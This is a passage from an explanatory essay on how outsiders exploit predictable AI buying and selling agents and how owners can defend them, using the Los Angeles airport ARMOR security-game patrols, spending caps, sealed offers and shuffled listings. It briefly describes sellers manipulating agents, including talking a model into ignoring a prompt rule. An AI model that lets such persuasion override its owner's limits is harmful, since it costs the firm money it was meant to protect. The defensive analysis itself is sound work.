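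But every new policy needs testing. If the true success rate is 95%, an owner needs about 200 test tasks to measure it to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. Changing the policy every 50 deals would mean running four tests for every real deal. Repeating a handful of tasks many times isn't a substitute because, as Milletarì and Kundu explain, it doesn't measure how the agent handles tasks outside the set. The owner can do less testing by preparing a few policies, testing them all thoroughly and drawing one at random for each deal.

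The size of the trade-off is still uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their reliability tests. Foster measured how much an opponent could win, but not how well the same models did other work. To measure the trade-off, an owner would have to run the same agent with and without a defence, and record both the share of jobs it completes on every attempt and the profit made by a forecaster who has studied it.

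### The patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have combined unpredictability with strict rules since long before today's AI agents existed. They had too few officers to put a checkpoint on every road into the airport, so they used to open a checkpoint one day and close it the next. Anyone who watched for a few days could work out which roads would be clear.

In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR, a program that draws their schedule at random. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* how it chooses the odds. The program treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. It assumes that an attacker knows how often the police cover each road but not where they will be on a given day. It then looks for the odds that leave the police best off when the attacker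 responds by picking the target that suits him best. The calculation accounts for the damage an attack could do, the chance of catching someone at each checkpoint and several types of attacker.

In the paper's illustration, the police can cover two of three roads. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets, and C does not. The program might cover A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C the remaining 15%. A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time.

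Suppose an attacker gains 10 from reaching A or B, 2 from reaching C, and nothing if caught. The weighted draw then leaves the attacker worse off than either equal odds or a fixed schedule. Under the weighted draw, the attacker has a 0.15 chance of escaping capture on A or B and a 0.7 chance on C, for an expected gain of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 or 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the police covered each road equally often, the attacker could expect 3.3 from attacking A. If they always covered A and B, the attacker would go to C and get 2.

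ARMOR randomizes only the choice between permitted schedules, and officers carry out each checkpoint as usual. They can require or forbid a particular checkpoint when they have special information. Frequent overrides would bring back a pattern, so ARMOR warns officers when an override conflicts with the odds, for example by forcing a combination that it would almost never choose. The researchers at first gave dog patrols very detailed schedules, but officers preferred looser ones that let them respond to events.

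In the researchers' model, three dog teams with weighted odds protected the terminals better than six with equal odds. Showing that ARMOR prevented attacks is much harder because attacks are so rare. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that seizures of guns and drugs rose after the program was introduced and that the police used it for another ten years. The rise in seizures could have had other causes.

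Fare dodging on the Los Angeles railway allowed a better test, since it happens every day. The first random schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the patrols. The researchers rebuilt the program to adjust to interruptions, then compared its patrols with ordinary ones over 21 days in 2013. The new patrols caught significantly more people without tickets. An agent's random plan would likewise have to adjust when a supplier runs out of stock or a website goes down.

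The method depends on a reasonable estimate of what each side stands to gain. It also assumes that the attacker watches before acting, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes legitimate doubts that this is always true. A seller who has dealt with a buying agent many times fits this assumption better than one who deals with the agent only once.

### Making a correct prediction worth less

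An owner can also leave the agent predictable but reduce what an outsider gains from predicting it. The simplest way is a spending cap in code, or a price floor if the agent sells things. A price floor set at cost would have stopped Anthropic's shopkeeper from selling metal cubes at a loss, whether or not customers had predicted its prices.

The seller of the used machine stands to gain $800 or lose $1,600 and spends $60 a deal studying the agent, so the seller's break-even accuracy is 69%. If the owner looks up recent sales of similar machines and has the software reject any price above $5,300, the seller can gain at most $300, and the break-even accuracy rises to (1,600 + 60)/(300 + 1,600), or 87%.

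A forecaster as good as Shapira and colleagues', with an AUC of 0.83, would fall short of that. If its scores are bell-shaped and the agent accepts half of such offers, about 75% of the predicted acceptances are correct. At that accuracy, the seller on average makes $140 per attempt without the cap and loses $235 per attempt with it.

The seller can improve on this by acting only on the best predictions. After spending the $60, the seller gains on average by asking for $5,300 whenever the chance of acceptance is above 84%, which happens in about 16% of deals. This gain averages only $21 across all deals, compared with $132 without the cap, so it no longer covers the $60.

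This assumes that the agent is as hard to predict at $5,300 as it was at $5,800. If it accepts any price up to the cap, a seller who discovers this will always ask for $5,300. The owner then overpays by $300 a deal, which is still better than $800. So a cap should reflect the item's normal price rather than the most the firm could afford.

The cap makes the owner miss some good deals. Suppose the machine is worth $6,000 to the firm, and one honest seller in ten can't go below $5,600. Rejecting that seller loses $400, or an average of $40 per honest seller. Against the selective seller in the example, the cap cuts the average overpayment from about $226 to $43. The cap is therefore worth having only if at least roughly one seller in five predicts the software's choices as that seller does. But it is easy to test, because testers only have to send offers above the cap and check that the software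 rejects them.

### Approval, sealed offers and hidden cues

Sending expensive offers to a person instead of rejecting them would save some of those lost deals. This review adds delay, and it helps only if the reviewer sometimes says no. The AI manager at Anthropic's shop gave little protection because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. An outsider can also split a large deal into several small ones, so the threshold should apply to the total over a week or a month as well as to each deal. Approval of large deals won't catch someone who takes an extra $2.45 from each of 10,000 small ones, so the owner has to find that by comparing average prices with the market.

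Sealed offers can stop dealers from profiting by predicting an agent's choices. Suppose the agent asks three dealers for one sealed price each by noon, then buys from the cheapest at the second-lowest price. If they ask for $5,000, $5,200 and $5,600, the first dealer wins and receives $5,200. A dealer willing to sell for $5,000 can't gain by asking for more, because a higher ask doesn't change what they receive if they win and may lose them the sale. Everyone knows how the agent will choose, but the price it pays the winner depends on the other dealers' offers. Replying first doesn't help either, because the agent opens all the offers together. The method needs several dealers who don't fix prices among themselves, and the agent has to wait until noon to buy.

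Removing irrelevant cues is effective against habits such as GPT-4.1's preference for the top left corner of a page. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference in the mock shop, so the software has to change what the agent sees. If the software shuffles eight listings before showing them to the agent, the agent still favours the top left corner, but each product has the same chance of being there, so a seller can't buy the advantage.

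Even when the listings are shuffled, the agent can still choose a worse product because of its position. The owner can reduce these mistakes by asking several times with the listings in different orders and taking the most common answer, though this multiplies the running cost. Repeating the question this way should make the agent both more reliable and harder to exploit. Rabanser and colleagues already test reliability by reordering data and rewording instructions without changing their meaning. If such a change alters a buying agent's decision, the owner has found an inconsistency that a seller might exploit. The owner should be careful about what else to hide from the agent, since a shop's ranking may contain useful information about quality.

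### Reasons to stay predictable

Customers and business partners often need to know what an agent will do. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves three out of five identical refund requests. This inconsistency could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. These requests have one right answer, and randomising would be unfair as well as unreliable. Predictability can also help suppliers, who can keep the right stock if they can foresee a regular order, and may charge less.

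Auditors need to know what counts as a failure before they start. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the test runs and reporting each measure separately, including how often the agent follows the rules and how often controls block a forbidden action. An agent that chooses at random can still meet such standards if the rules specify which choices are allowed. Testing is harder when the owner can't control or record the source of the variation.

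Being predictable can even make a player better off. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with a small game between a leader and a follower.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | Leader 2, follower 1 | Leader 4, follower 0 |
| Leader plays B | Leader 1, follower 0 | Leader 3, follower 2 |

If both move at the same time, the leader should play A, which gives it a higher score whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B beforehand, the follower plays D and the leader gets 3. Committing to toss a coin between A and B is better still. The follower then expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it plays D and the leader gets an average of 3.5. The leader benefits when the follower knows the odds, as long as the leader will stick to them.

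A buying agent can make a similar commitment by always breaking off talks after an overpriced offer. This raises the machine seller's break-even accuracy to 69%, from 7.5% when the agent refuses the offer and goes on negotiating. A firm that announces this rule makes its agent easier to predict and less profitable to test. The threat has to be real, so it is better to put the rule in code than in a prompt, which a persuasive seller might talk the model into ignoring. The rule will sometimes end talks with a seller who made an honest mistake. Sellers who know the price limit may ask for just under it, so the firm should set the limit at a price it is willing to pay.
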